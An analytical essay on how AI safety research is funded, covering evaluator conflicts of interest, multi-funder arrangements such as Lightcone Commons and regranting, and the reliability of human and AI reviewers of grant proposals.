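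Bass makes a stronger charge against METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic because the wealth of METR's funders depends on Anthropic's success, and says METR is in effect on the company's payroll. He adds that the same funders pay for journalism that warns about AI, and that this creates demand for evaluators like METR.

METR's rules exclude the most direct form of this influence. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose fortune came from oil, and the Packard Foundation, whose fortune came from Hewlett-Packard. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as part of how METR keeps its research accurate.

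The ban on employees' donations appears to be stricter than METR's earlier policy. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. She also said that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that AI companies gave it free access to their models.

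METR still uses a significant amount of free computing on AI companies' models, which remains a weakness because a company could make METR's work harder by withdrawing it. Barnes explained that METR also has to compete with these companies for staff, because it needs people who understand how the newest models work. An evaluator who hopes to work for one of these companies later might hesitate to offend it. A company could plausibly gain influence in either way, but neither is evidence that METR has softened a result.

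METR's rules don't exclude outside investors in AI companies either. METR accepts grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and Tallinn is that fund's main donor, so some of its money comes from an investor in Anthropic. To show that METR depends financially on Anthropic, Bass would need to know how much of METR's budget would disappear if Anthropic's shares fell, and a list of funders doesn't show that.

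Some public evidence weighs against this concern. METR found in an experiment that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, an awkward result for companies that sell such tools. Moskovitz told the *New York Times* that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which would probably reduce the value of the shares he gave away. Muehlhauser has said that AI companies' safety precautions are inadequate and that several grantees regularly criticise the companies. A colleague collected examples of this criticism, but two came from journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

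This is only weak evidence of independence. An organisation can criticise AI companies in general and still be lenient towards one of them, or publish an unwelcome study and leave a more damaging one unfinished. Nobody seems to have run the best test, which would be to compare evaluators with different funders on the same model and evidence, and see whether those with ties to Anthropic's investors judge Anthropic more favourably.

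Donors can also influence a field without putting pressure on anyone. They tend to fund people whose views they share, so those people keep their jobs and train the next generation, while people who disagree find other work. Some commenters expect donors who made their money at Anthropic to prefer technical research to campaigns against building more powerful AI, but most of these donors have not given anything yet. Good Ventures' withdrawals are better evidence, because they show that a donor's preferences can decide which organisations get funding, though not that a donor has changed an evaluator's findings.

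Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser acknowledged in 2024 that some organisations might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies. METR's parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, reportedly avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest, although it had accepted a grant in 2022.

The new wealth may make such funders harder to find. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the founders can give away most of their shares and still help run Anthropic, because each keeps a say in how their controlling share votes as long as they keep 2% of the shares held at the listing. An evaluator that took their money would be judging a company its donors still helped to control. METR's rules stop it from accepting such gifts, so it will have to raise its budget from the remaining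 donors. It will also have to offer salaries that can compete with those at AI companies and at other AI safety organisations, which will be growing on Anthropic money.

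## What would more funders change?

Adding funders who judge projects independently would get more good projects funded, but also more bad ones. Much of the money that appears to diversify funding in 2026 has less of both effects, because the people deciding how to spend it already advise other funders.

### Coefficient Giving's own case

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that other funders can correct the funder's blind spots. Coefficient Giving reports that it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making some independent grants in that area. This is only one case, but the account is more credible because a funder has little reason to invent its own mistake.

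Outside donors can also fund excellent projects that Good Ventures won't. This is partly why Coefficient Giving estimates that its recommendations to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants.

In policy work, it matters who the donor is. A right-of-centre think tank is better off with right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy is better off with European ones. A dollar from such a donor can do more than a dollar from Good Ventures, even if both pay for the same report. For this sort of reason, *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* recommends setting different funding bars for different kinds of money.

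Coefficient Giving's last argument was that AI safety was short of money. It estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. If climate giving has stayed the same, it is now five to eight times the $1.85 billion that the thirteen main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. In any case, more giving by Good Ventures would ease a general shortage of money just as well as a new donor would.

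### How a cap creates a match

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Suppose an organisation wants a budget of $5 million, has raised $1.5 million from other donors, and won't take more than half of its budget from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving can then give at most $1.5 million, which leaves the organisation with $3 million. If a new donor gives $500,000, Coefficient Giving can match it, and the budget rises to $4 million.

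If the organisation caps Coefficient Giving's share of its funding at *c*, each outside dollar lets it accept *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) dollars more from Coefficient Giving. That is 67 cents with a cap of 40%, $1 at 50% and $1.50 at 60%. Once the organisation has everything it asked for, another outside dollar just replaces one of Coefficient Giving's.

An outside donor should count only part of the unlocked dollar as a gain, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else. Suppose the last dollar Good Ventures spends does one unit of good, and a dollar given to this organisation does 1.5. The outside dollar does 1.5 units directly. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from the marginal project to this organisation, which adds 0.5. The total is two units, the bottom of Coefficient Giving's range of two to five.

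The organisation would have to be three times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant to reach the top of the range through matching alone. If it is no better than the marginal grant, the match adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to the formal one-to-one matches that Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered.

### Can most organisations diversify?

After FTX collapsed, almost everyone in the field agreed that organisations should find more donors, but most of them arguably can't. If a field's organisations all raise money from the same funders, the largest funder's average share of their budgets, weighted by budget size, must equal its share of the whole field's funding. An organisation can replace some of Coefficient Giving's money with a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that fund then has less to give other organisations, which will depend more on Coefficient Giving.

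One critic who made this argument calculated that Open Philanthropy supplied 89% of effective altruism's funding in 2023. The critic concluded that small groups could find several donors, but that doing so was in general basically impossible for organisations with budgets above $5 million. The 89% covers all causes, not just AI safety, but the same reasoning applies whatever the share.

The objection is much weaker on the 2026 figures. If every grantee refused to take more than half of its money from Coefficient Giving, Coefficient Giving could give no more than the other funders combined. In 2025 that would have limited it to $157 million of the $409 million it gave. In 2026 the other funders expect to give $852 million, so it could give $852 million of its $1 billion.

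This assumes that the other funders' money goes to the same organisations in the right proportions, which is unlikely. For an organisation that won't take money from the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving makes up 62% of the remaining funding. Large organisations also still find it hard to replace their main funder. Epoch AI's *Support us* names many donors, but for October 2026 it lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving and $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a 50-fold difference.

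Other organisations have several large institutional funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from a technical safety nonprofit, names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. If one withdrew, FAR.AI would at least have others that already knew its work.

An organisation can depend less on a large funder without taking donors from other AI safety groups by raising money from people who would not otherwise give to the field. This takes years of building relationships, and the new donors may want to fund different work. An organisation can also reduce its dependence by spending less. One that gets half its money from Coefficient Giving could do without that funding by halving its budget, but few would want to.

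### Five chances instead of one

Suppose each of five funders, judging independently, accepts a good project 50% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. All five would reject 3% of good projects (0.5⁵) and 59% of bad ones (0.9⁵), so at least one would accept 97% of good projects and 41% of bad ones.

The last column of the table supposes that 20 of every 100 projects are good.

| Independent funders | Good projects accepted by at least one | Bad projects accepted by at least one | Share of accepted projects that are good |
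|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 28% |

The second funder is worth far more than the fifth. Out of 100 projects, the second adds five good ones and about seven bad ones to those funded, while the fifth adds 0.6 good ones and about five bad ones. If a good project is worth ten times its cost and a bad one only wastes the money spent on it, the fifth funder is barely worth having, and it probably isn't worth having if some of the bad projects do harm.

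Independent funders can also filter projects. If a project needs approval from at least two of the five, 81% of good projects pass and only 8% of bad ones, which beats a single funder on both counts. An organisation that won't take more than half its money from one source in effect follows this rule, because it needs at least two funders. This suits an organisation with a budget of several million dollars, but it would suit the researcher with the probes much less, since finding a second funder for half of her $60,000 could take longer than the first application.

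These benefits depend on having enough people to read the applications. If five funders shared the evaluators that one had before, and all five read every application, each funder would have 36 minutes per application instead of three hours. If this doubled each funder's chance of accepting a bad project from 10% to 20%, 67% of bad projects would get funding from at least one of the five.

They also depend on the funders judging projects independently. If the five funders all adopted a single verdict half the time and judged separately otherwise, 73% of good projects and 25% of bad ones would be accepted by at least one funder. If they always copied each other, the figures would be 50% and 10%, the same as for one funder. AI safety funders share staff, advisers and friends, and they ask each other about applicants, so five of them are probably equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.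 How many fewer is unknown, because funders don't publish which applications they have all seen and what each decided.

### Projects that other funders turned down

A new donor faces adverse selection, meaning the projects still looking for money are worse on average than those that first applied. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023) warns that other grantmakers sometimes have a reason for not funding a fairly well-known project.

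With the invented figures, a project has a 56% chance of being good if the first funder to consider it likes it. If four funders have already examined and rejected the project and a fifth likes it, the chance is only 11%. If the other four never judged it on its merits, the chance is still 56%.

Some reasons for rejecting a proposal are hard to guess from the proposal itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, Scott Alexander tells rejected applicants that in some cases a reviewer worried that terrorists or dictators might use the project if it succeeded. An outside donor who read only the application might conclude that other funders had overlooked a strong applicant.

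Evaluators can take this reasoning too far. Alexander describes reviewers who argued that an applicant who looked amazing in every way must know of a better-suited funder and be relying on it for the money. If that funder said no, they reasoned, this would be strong evidence against the project, so Alexander should reject it too. If the other funder reasoned the same way about Alexander's programme, both could reject a good project without either judging it on its merits.

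In the same post, Linch also lists several advantages of having more funders, and does not conclude that the field should have few. Different grantmakers know different people, so they may find excellent projects that others overlook. Competition encourages grantmakers to be fast. Applicants may also be less afraid to criticise a funder if they can seek money elsewhere.

In a reply, Manifund questioned whether preventing adverse selection was worth much effort. A university admitting a class has to worry about its average student, but an early investor can still profit after 99 failures if the hundredth company becomes another Facebook. Manifund thought AI safety funding was closer to the second case. This comparison is reasonable as long as failed projects only waste money.

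Some failed projects also do harm. A project might publish a way to remove an AI model's safeguards, or lobby so clumsily that lawmakers stop listening to other AI safety groups. When several funders can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders each independently have a 10% chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, the chance that it gets money is about 65%, even though on average nine of the ten would refuse.

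A funder can reduce this risk by asking those who refused why they did, and by treating a serious worry about harm differently from a lack of enthusiasm. She can reasonably back the probe project if a colleague just thinks it is dull. But if three independent specialists think a project would make dangerous models easier to build, a fourth who disagrees should suspect that she is wrong.

### Donors who wait for others to pay

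More donors can also mean more waiting for someone else to give first. Lightcone Commons contrasts charity with business, where investors want to come in early because they get more of the company for each dollar. Donors would rather give last, because if somebody else pays for a project that everyone likes, a donor can save her money for the things only she cares about.

Suppose two donors both want a $100,000 project to happen. Each would pay for all of it if necessary, but each waits in case the other does, and the applicant spends a few more months without an answer. This problem hardly arises with a single dominant funder, which has nobody else to wait for.

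Donors can make their gifts conditional on other donors giving. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if other funders put in $10 million. Such a condition gets money into a common pool, but the donors still have to agree on who pays for which project. The S-process is one way to do that.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund developed the method with Tallinn's money. Evaluators first estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. They then vote on which topics to discuss first and revise their numbers during the discussion. Donors similarly state how far they want to follow each evaluator. Software calculates the grants from both sets of numbers.

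Lightcone Commons uses a version of this method for many donors. Oliver Habryka describes a round in the 2026 announcement, *Lightcone Commons*. Applicants write one application with sections on the work, what they would do with the money, the people involved and logistics. Staff rate it from one to five stars and label it by subject. Evaluators then rank projects in the order they would fund them if they were the only donor. They can leave out applications on subjects they don't know, and can recommend organisations that haven't applied.

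Each donor makes a similar list, which can contain evaluators, projects or both. For example, a donor might give her first $500,000 to one evaluator's choices and split the rest between that evaluator and a second. Habryka suggests that donors spend about ten hours if they need to work out which evaluators to trust, and 50 if they want to choose projects themselves.

When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $3 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, and another is giving $1 million and would fund it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, so the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone, which brings each donor's total to $75,000.

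Donors can see the projected grants before committing anything. If one donor changes a budget or a list, the others can respond, and the round ends only when everyone has approved the result. Donors then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bars those who miss the deadline from future rounds.

This reduces the incentive to wait but doesn't remove it. In the example, the larger donor could leave the project off her list and let the smaller one pay the whole $150,000, saving herself $75,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but not without being obvious. That is a good safeguard among a few donors who know each other, but it might work less well among a hundred strangers.

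Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, with discounts for large amounts. A $60,000 grant to our researcher would cost them $63,000. Lightcone Commons would keep $1,800, and the evaluators whose recommendations the donors followed would share $1,200. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000, which could attract good people who wouldn't take a grantmaking job. But evaluators earn the fee by winning donors' trust, and they keep the money whether or not the projects succeed. Donors can stop following a poor evaluator in later rounds, though they may not know for years which evaluators were right, as with technical grants generally.

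The method doesn't give evaluators more time either. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, Mowshowitz and the other evaluators were each expected to spend 30 hours on the more than 200 applications left after a first filter. Divided evenly, that is nine minutes per application for each evaluator, or 1.8 hours for twelve evaluators combined, which is less than the Long-Term Future Fund's average. Mowshowitz often spent much longer than 30 hours and still felt "starved for time". He hopes that letting evaluators skip subjects will help at Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there should expect to spend 40 to 50 hours getting started and 20 to 30 hours in each later round.

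### The first round of Lightcone Commons

Habryka planned for a first round of about $20 million. By November 2026 Manifund expected $45 million, and Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants. The projects have not had time to produce results, but we can already learn a good deal from the list of donors and evaluators about the kind of diversity the platform adds.

The pledges in the announcement came to about $24 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied 62% of that, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund another 16%. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The effective number of funders was about four, more than in the field as a whole, but most of the money came from people and funds that had supported AI safety for years. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI companies.

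The round did change who decided. Most of Moskovitz's giving goes through Coefficient Giving, but the evaluators in this round included early AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, and Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who wrote about grand narratives in grant applications. A project that Coefficient Giving had rejected could get some of Moskovitz's money if he followed an evaluator who liked it.

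However, these evaluators are not independent of the rest of the field. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares both judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Soares and Yudkowsky both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka personally chooses who takes part, unless a donor brings her own evaluator.

The evaluators can also read and comment on each other's reasoning. If one knows that another team has already tried the same probes, she can tell the rest, which improves everybody's judgement. But a mistake stated confidently spreads in the same way. Evaluators could get most of the benefit and keep more of their independence by recording their own rankings before they read anyone else's.

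Lightcone Commons gives donors and evaluators no way to block a grant that others want to make. Habryka wants people with very different views to be able to cooperate, and a veto would let the most cautious participant decide for everyone. The platform therefore does little to prevent the unilateralist's curse. An evaluator who thinks a project is dangerous can only try to persuade its supporters. Habryka can refuse to process a grant through the platform's own nonprofit or company, but the donor could then pay the applicant directly.

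### Regrantors who decide alone

Manifund's regranting program is the existing design closest to the calculation in which one funder's yes is enough. That should make regrantors good at finding unusual projects but bad at stopping harmful ones. Their grants are usually small, which limits the money wasted but not necessarily the harm, since a dangerous result may be cheap to produce.

Regranting also changes whom applicants try to impress. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), Nathan Young reports hearing that friend groups started to perform for the FTX Future Fund's regrantors. He also heard at least one story of a regrantor choosing people they found attractive. This is hearsay, but the risk is plausible when one person can award money in a social setting.

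The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private to avoid distorting relationships in the community. Austin Chen of Manifund respects the reasoning but thinks it may not have worked. Manifund names its regrantors, so a stranger can at least find out whom to approach. Chen also thinks the Future Fund's major errors were good grants it failed to make. If so, regranting should get more credit for the projects regrantors find, but missed projects are hard to count because they leave little trace.

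Lightcone Commons combines regranting with a later check. Donors can give a "direct grantor" a budget for immediate grants. Suppose a grantor pays our researcher $15,000 to start work, and the next round awards her project $60,000. The first $15,000 of the award goes back to the grantor's budget, and the researcher gets the other $45,000. If the round awards her nothing, the grantor's budget stays $15,000 smaller unless a donor tops it up. A grantor who never persuades anyone else to fund their choices therefore runs out of money, but a bad project could do harm before then.

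This should also speed up grantmaking. One reader complained that applicants to the quarterly rounds would wait two to five months. Habryka replied that the average would be closer to two months, that direct grants would be much faster, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

### New money, new judgement and new pitches

The table compares how far each arrangement adds money or judgement, and how it affects the number of pitches applicants write.

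| Arrangement | Money | Judgement | Pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving advising other donors | New | Mostly Coefficient Giving's | Few extra |
| The UK's Alignment Project | New, from many partners | One shared process | One |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Tallinn's, now with Moskovitz's | Twelve evaluators who confer | One |
| Lightcone Commons | Mostly from existing donors | About fifteen evaluators, some from other funds | One for everyone |
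| Manifund's regrantors | Small budgets | Each regrantor decides alone | One public page, plus personal approaches |
| Astralis's own call | Largely new | A separate team | One more, on a new theme |

The first row is probably the largest source of new money, but it adds little new judgement. According to Berger, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the amount it directed from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025. These donors turn down many of its recommendations, but they will rarely find a project that it has missed. The extra money is still very valuable to applicants whom Coefficient Giving's staff rate highly but Good Ventures won't support, though it changes almost nothing for applicants whom the staff misjudge.

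A new funder with its own team gives such people a second chance, but they have to write another application. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call run with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safer. The first form should take under an hour for someone who already has a project in mind. Our researcher could apply by arguing that a smaller country might use her probes to evaluate American models independently. That may be true, but it has little to do with why she wants to study probes. If ten more funders each publish a call with its own theme, she will have to invent a different reason for each application.

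With a common application, applicants don't have to write a new application for each funder. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some applicants did not have to write anything new. Themed funds can use the same system. An application through Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, which Ought sponsors, also enters the main round.

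The researcher then has to write one application for readers with very different views, so she can't tailor her reasons to each. She might list every benefit she can think of, which would make her impact story longer but no more reliable. But Lightcone Commons lets applicants structure their answers as they like and edit them after submitting. If an evaluator asks whether the probes would still work on a larger model, she can add her answer to the application, where every other evaluator will see it.

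## What would technical reviewers change?

Technical reviewers would mainly help funders turn down projects whose methods can't work. They would help less in choosing between sound projects, because experienced researchers often disagree about which research matters most, and someone who understands a method may not know what an AI company will do with the result.

### What an expert can check

The researcher who wants $60,000 for her probes is relying on four things happening. The probes have to work on small models, they have to work on large ones, a company has to install them, and they have to catch sabotage that an engineer would have missed.

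An interpretability specialist could examine much of the first step on paper. He would ask where the examples of deliberately faulty code will come from and how she will separate sabotage from honest mistakes. If the sabotaged programs in her training data are longer than the others, the probes might only learn to recognise long programs. He would probably also know whether another team had tried the same thing, and could judge from her earlier code whether she can do the work.

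He can make an informed guess about the second step from how similar methods fared on larger models. He may know no more than the grantmaker about the third. An engineer who runs monitoring at an AI company would be better to ask about that step, since she knows what current tools miss and how much cost or delay the company would accept. The last step depends on which other safeguards companies will have in a few years, and nobody is an expert on that. Someone who hires for safety jobs could best assess the indirect benefit, which is that the grant would prepare the researcher for one.

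A funder that asks one reviewer for an overall score will therefore get a mix of knowledge and guesswork. It would learn more by asking each reviewer only about the steps they know.

### What a review is worth

In the invented example about convincing stories, an evaluator who can't check methods is left with 66 proposals, of which 18 (27%) are strong. Suppose a technical reviewer then approves 80% of the strong proposals and 20% of the weak ones. The reviewer would approve 14.4 strong proposals and 9.6 weak ones, so 60% of the approved proposals (14.4 ÷ 24) would be strong.

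A less accurate reviewer, who approves 60% of the strong proposals and 40% of the weak ones, raises the chance only to 36% and rejects seven of the 18 strong proposals. Adding more reviewers like him helps slowly. If fifteen of them voted independently and the majority decided, the chance would be 58%, still slightly below what the one good reviewer achieves. If they all made the same mistakes because none of them knew the subject, the majority vote would be no more accurate than a single reviewer's.

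Reviewing proposals takes much less time than doing the research. At two hours per proposal, the better reviewer would spend 132 hours on all 66. The 24 approved proposals would include about eight more strong ones than 24 picked at random, so each extra strong project would take about 17 hours of reviewing. The less accurate reviewer would need about 50 hours. A six-month project takes a full-time researcher around 900 hours.

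The example so far assumes the reviewer can spot any kind of weakness. A reviewer who can judge only methods will also approve projects that would work but wouldn't reduce risk. The table shows how well a perfect judge of methods could do, depending on why the 48 weak proposals are weak.

| Share of weak proposals whose method can't work | Share of approved proposals that are strong |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
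| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 79% |

If half of the weak proposals have sound methods, even perfect technical review leaves the funder with more weak projects than strong ones. No AI safety funder seems to have published figures we could use to judge which row is realistic. Linch's account of the Long-Term Future Fund is mildly encouraging. When the managers declined a project they had seriously considered, their usual reason was doubt about the applicant's ability or fit, which an expert can often check. But those reasons reflect only the weaknesses the managers noticed.

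### How well experts judge grant applications

Science funders have used expert reviewers for decades, so there is good evidence on how often reviewers agree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found an average reliability of 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the funder. A reliability of 1 would mean that differences in scores came entirely from differences between applications, and researchers commonly call 0.75 good.

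Reviewers hand-picked for their knowledge of a subject agreed slightly less than general panel members, though Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite before analysing the data. Reviewers' stable habits, such as general harshness, explained only about 3% of the disagreement, so a funder couldn't reduce it much by dropping the harshest reviewers.

Two specialists may score the probe project differently because each noticed a different flaw, and both flaws may be real. A funder who looks only at the average score wouldn't learn what those flaws were, so the written comments may be more useful than the scores.

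A single reviewer's score is less reliable than an average. At the Austrian Science Fund, the reliability of one reviewer was 0.26. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is:

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With the Austrian figure, two reviewers would reach 0.41 and four would reach 0.58, but passing 0.75 would take nine. The Norwegian funders averaged 4.7 reviews per application. At that rate, and at an hour per review, the Long-Term Future Fund would have needed about 4,100 hours for its 878 applications in its busy year to March 2023. Its whole staff had about 2,700 hours. Reviewing only the more promising half of the applications, twice each, would have taken 878 hours.

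Reviewers agree more often about poor applications than about excellent ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports how often pairs of reviewers agreed on which side of a hypothetical funding cut-off an application fell. The pairs agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Part of the gap comes from the scale, since rating an application "good" rather than "excellent" can put it below the cut-off, while "fair" and "deficient" are both clearly below it.

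Reviewers can agree and still choose the wrong projects, so it also matters whether their scores predict results. Li and Agha (2015) compared review scores with later results for 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants that scored one standard deviation worse than the average funded grant led to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents, so the scores had some predictive value.

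However, a reanalysis found that almost all of the scores' predictive power was in the top 2%. Among the rest of the top 20%, where funders usually have to set the cutoff, scores predicted almost nothing. In a pair of grants, the more productive one would have had the better score only about 54% of the time. Even the predictive power in the top 2% might partly reflect fame, because well-known scientists may get both better scores and more citations.

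These studies concern established sciences, and citations are a poor measure of whether safety research reduces risk. Still, the results suggest that AI safety funders should rely on technical reviewers more to find serious faults than to rank the remaining proposals. Mistakes near the funding bar do little harm if those projects are about equally good, but much more if a few exceptional projects produce most of the benefit and reviewers can't tell them from the good ones.

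### How well safety researchers agree

There is much less evidence about AI safety proposals. The best comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which collected human judgements to build a test of whether AI models can judge such proposals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

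Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Afterwards, researchers agreed with those outside their discussion pair 49% of the time. This rose to 68% only when the researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of comparisons.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Clearer proposals and better-informed reviewers could reduce these disagreements. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty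 should count. A specialist can't settle those by reading the probe proposal more carefully.

Experts might do better with real applications. The same model wrote all the proposals, so they may have varied less in quality than real applications usually do, which would make them harder to rank. The researchers also sometimes judged work outside their own area. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that each researcher had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A specialist with two hours would probably give a more considered answer, though nobody seems to have tested whether two such specialists would agree.

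For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time, so experts would contradict the chosen answer in nearly a quarter of even these clear cases.

### AI reviewers

The best model in the August paper, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. None of the other 18 models did measurably better than guessing. With so many models, one might score 60% by luck, but Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real ability. Doing well on other tasks doesn't guarantee this ability. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

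The score measures a model's agreement with the ten researchers, who could be wrong. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which project in each pair did more good, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could get a low score. A high score would show that a model can predict what experienced researchers would prefer. This would be useful to a funder that can't consult them, but the model would also repeat any mistakes they share.

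Some of the models' errors are faults no matter which proposal is better. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order in which a model saw two proposals, its stated preference shifted by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. With the question removed, they improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The sample is small, but funders should take the result seriously because a call for proposals is a question of this kind. An AI reviewer that has read the call might favour applicants who repeat its language.

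Models seem to do better when somebody has already chosen the question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested this in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the question that technical reviewers ask most often, which is whether a method is sound. It tests models on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The answer key comes from the conference reviewers' scores, so this is again a test of agreement with people.

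For now, funders could use AI to look for flaws in a method or for earlier work, and leave people to judge importance. They could also have an AI agent try the first step of a project. An agent could train simple probes on a small model before the funder decides on the $60,000. The results would be better evidence than anyone's opinion of whether the probes will work. This would suit experiments that cost little to run, but not theory or work that needs access to a company's systems. If the agent finished most of the project in a day, the funder would also have to ask what six months of the researcher's time would add.

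### Who reviews technical proposals now

Coefficient Giving relies largely on staff with research backgrounds, such as Mendel. Technical advisers also helped Open Philanthropy draw up the 21 research areas in its 2025 call. Experts therefore influence which projects people propose as well as which ones get funded. If the advisers overlook a promising subject, few people will apply to work on it, and the staff may not include anyone who can recognise a good proposal.

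The UK's Alignment Project brings in outside experts only after its assessors have cut more than 800 applications to 101. If all 60 of its grants came from that shortlist, the assessors made about 94% of the rejections before the experts saw any applications. This saves the experts a lot of reading, but they can't reconsider a project with an excellent method that was rejected because its first application was clumsy.

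The earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants used more than 150 outside reviewers from the start. If three of them read each of the roughly 300 applications, each reviewer had about six to read. A workload this small makes it easier to recruit busy researchers, but someone has to find 150 of them and match each to suitable applications.

Schmidt Sciences' advisers, Zhang and Cotra, have both made grants elsewhere in the field. If all funders consult the same experts, an applicant those experts misjudge will have little chance of funding anywhere.

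### Time and conflicts of interest

Funders that have trouble hiring researchers as grantmakers could instead pay them for a few hours of reviewing. Reviewing our researcher's proposal would take an afternoon and wouldn't require the reviewer to give up a research career. Some researchers seem to have time for this, at least in interpretability, where Braun had heard that leading researchers get fewer questions about proposals than they could handle.

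Reviewers with nothing at stake are harder to find. In a small field, the person who knows most about probes may be the researcher's friend, her former supervisor or someone planning the same experiment. A competitor could delay her with minor objections or use her idea. If the funder excludes everyone with a connection, it may be left with reviewers who don't know the subject. Often the funder will do better to ask a connected specialist for specific, checkable facts, such as whether a published experiment already answers the researcher's question, and let somebody else make the recommendation.

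Reviewers may also favour their own kind of research, even without any personal connection. Carnehl and colleagues point out that panel members have a reason to inflate scores in their own field, because high scores can bring it more money. Some large science funders prevent this by dividing the budget with a formula. The European Research Council, for instance, has funded each panel in proportion to what its applicants request.

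But that solution rewards fields where evaluation is unreliable. Weak applicants have a better chance there, so more of them apply, and the field's budget grows. At the other extreme, applicants know exactly who will win, so those who expect to lose stay away. The field's budget then shrinks, the next weakest applicants expect to lose too, and eventually nobody applies. An AI safety funder that used such a formula might move money from experiments it can judge well to theory it can't. Setting each area's budget in advance would avoid this, but the funder would then have to decide which areas matter most, and experts are least reliable at that.

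Reviewers can have strong opinions about whole research areas. Shlegeris thinks mechanistic interpretability has probably been bad for the field, while someone who has spent years on it presumably disagrees. Either could accurately judge whether an experiment in that area would work, but their overall scores would mostly reflect what they already thought of the area. A funder could ask both about the method and compare their answers. The sceptic's approval would be better evidence that the experiment is sound than the enthusiast's.

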